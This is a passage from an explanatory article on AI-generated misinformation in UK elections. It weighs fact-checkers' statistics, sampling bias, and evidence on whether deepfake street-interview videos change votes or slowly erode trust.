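The bias from this could be large. If a harmful item were ten times as likely as a harmless one to enter the collection, the 46 harmful items and 66 others would correspond to a population in which only about 6.5% of items had the potential for harm. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a regulator can't use the 41.1% figure to estimate how much of the AI content on Facebook is dangerous.

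The model also needs more testing. Cunliffe-Jones says researchers still need to independently compare its predictions of potential harm with what happened. He also acknowledges that getting different people to apply the criteria consistently is difficult. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studied an early trial thought the model could help fact-checkers concentrate on urgent claims. That use is reasonable even if the forecasts are rough, since fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check.

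*What's the harm?* (2026), which Full Fact published in October, put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks. This figure needs similar caution because it measures what fact-checkers choose to examine, which depends on what spreads, what they can test and what seems new.

The later figure of nearly a quarter is also hard to compare with the 27 or more checks involving suspected AI in October 2025, which were equal to about half of Full Fact's average monthly output that year. AI fakery probably did not halve between the two. Suspected involvement is a broader category than AI-generated false content, and October 2025 was unusual because of a wave of false stories about personal freedoms. Full Fact said in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) that it was not trying to measure the trend rigorously.

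### Few votes changed, or harm that builds up

The evidence is fairly strong that videos like these have changed few votes. The experiments on persuasion find small effects, Abdullah's total rules out a large one in his case, and the Commission saw no significant deepfakes affecting the Scottish election. Carman reports that Sam Hartley, the Commission's director of policy, said in April that no deepfake had yet meaningfully affected a UK election.

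The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the media regulator Ofcom, accepts that misinformation poses real threats but suggests there are "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting". If a video of invented voters changes almost nobody's vote, strict rules against it could easily harm free expression more than they protect the election.

Others think counting votes misses the main danger. In its June report, Full Fact argued that some people spread false material to create so much uncertainty that people begin to lose trust in all information. On this view, the street interviews matter because they add to thousands of similar posts. Each post might make people slightly more mistaken about what others think, or slightly less willing to believe the next real interview they see.

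Repetition makes claims more believable, so this is plausible, but small effects do not simply add up. People forget most of what they scroll past, opposing messages partly cancel out, and the tenth AI-made vox pop may persuade fewer people than the first because viewers have learned to expect them. Some of the growing doubt is also healthy. A person who stops trusting anonymous street interviews on Facebook judges evidence better, unless the same doubt spreads to agency photographs and news reports.

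The 2026 surveys are inconclusive. Many people said misinformation had damaged their trust, but soon afterwards they voted in unusually large numbers and mostly said the elections were well run. Misinformation could still be doing slow damage that these figures don't show, though the case for that currently rests much more on plausible reasoning than on measurement. That possibility is a good reason to keep monitoring the effects, but it gives little support for treating either of these videos as a serious threat.

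Better evidence would require researchers to follow the same people for several years, recording what they saw as well as what they believed. Surveys alone can't do this because people don't reliably know when they have seen AI-made content. Platforms record what each user views, and Full Fact wants the Government to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to give independent researchers secure access to platform data. With it, researchers could have counted how many people watched the clip of street interviews before it disappeared.
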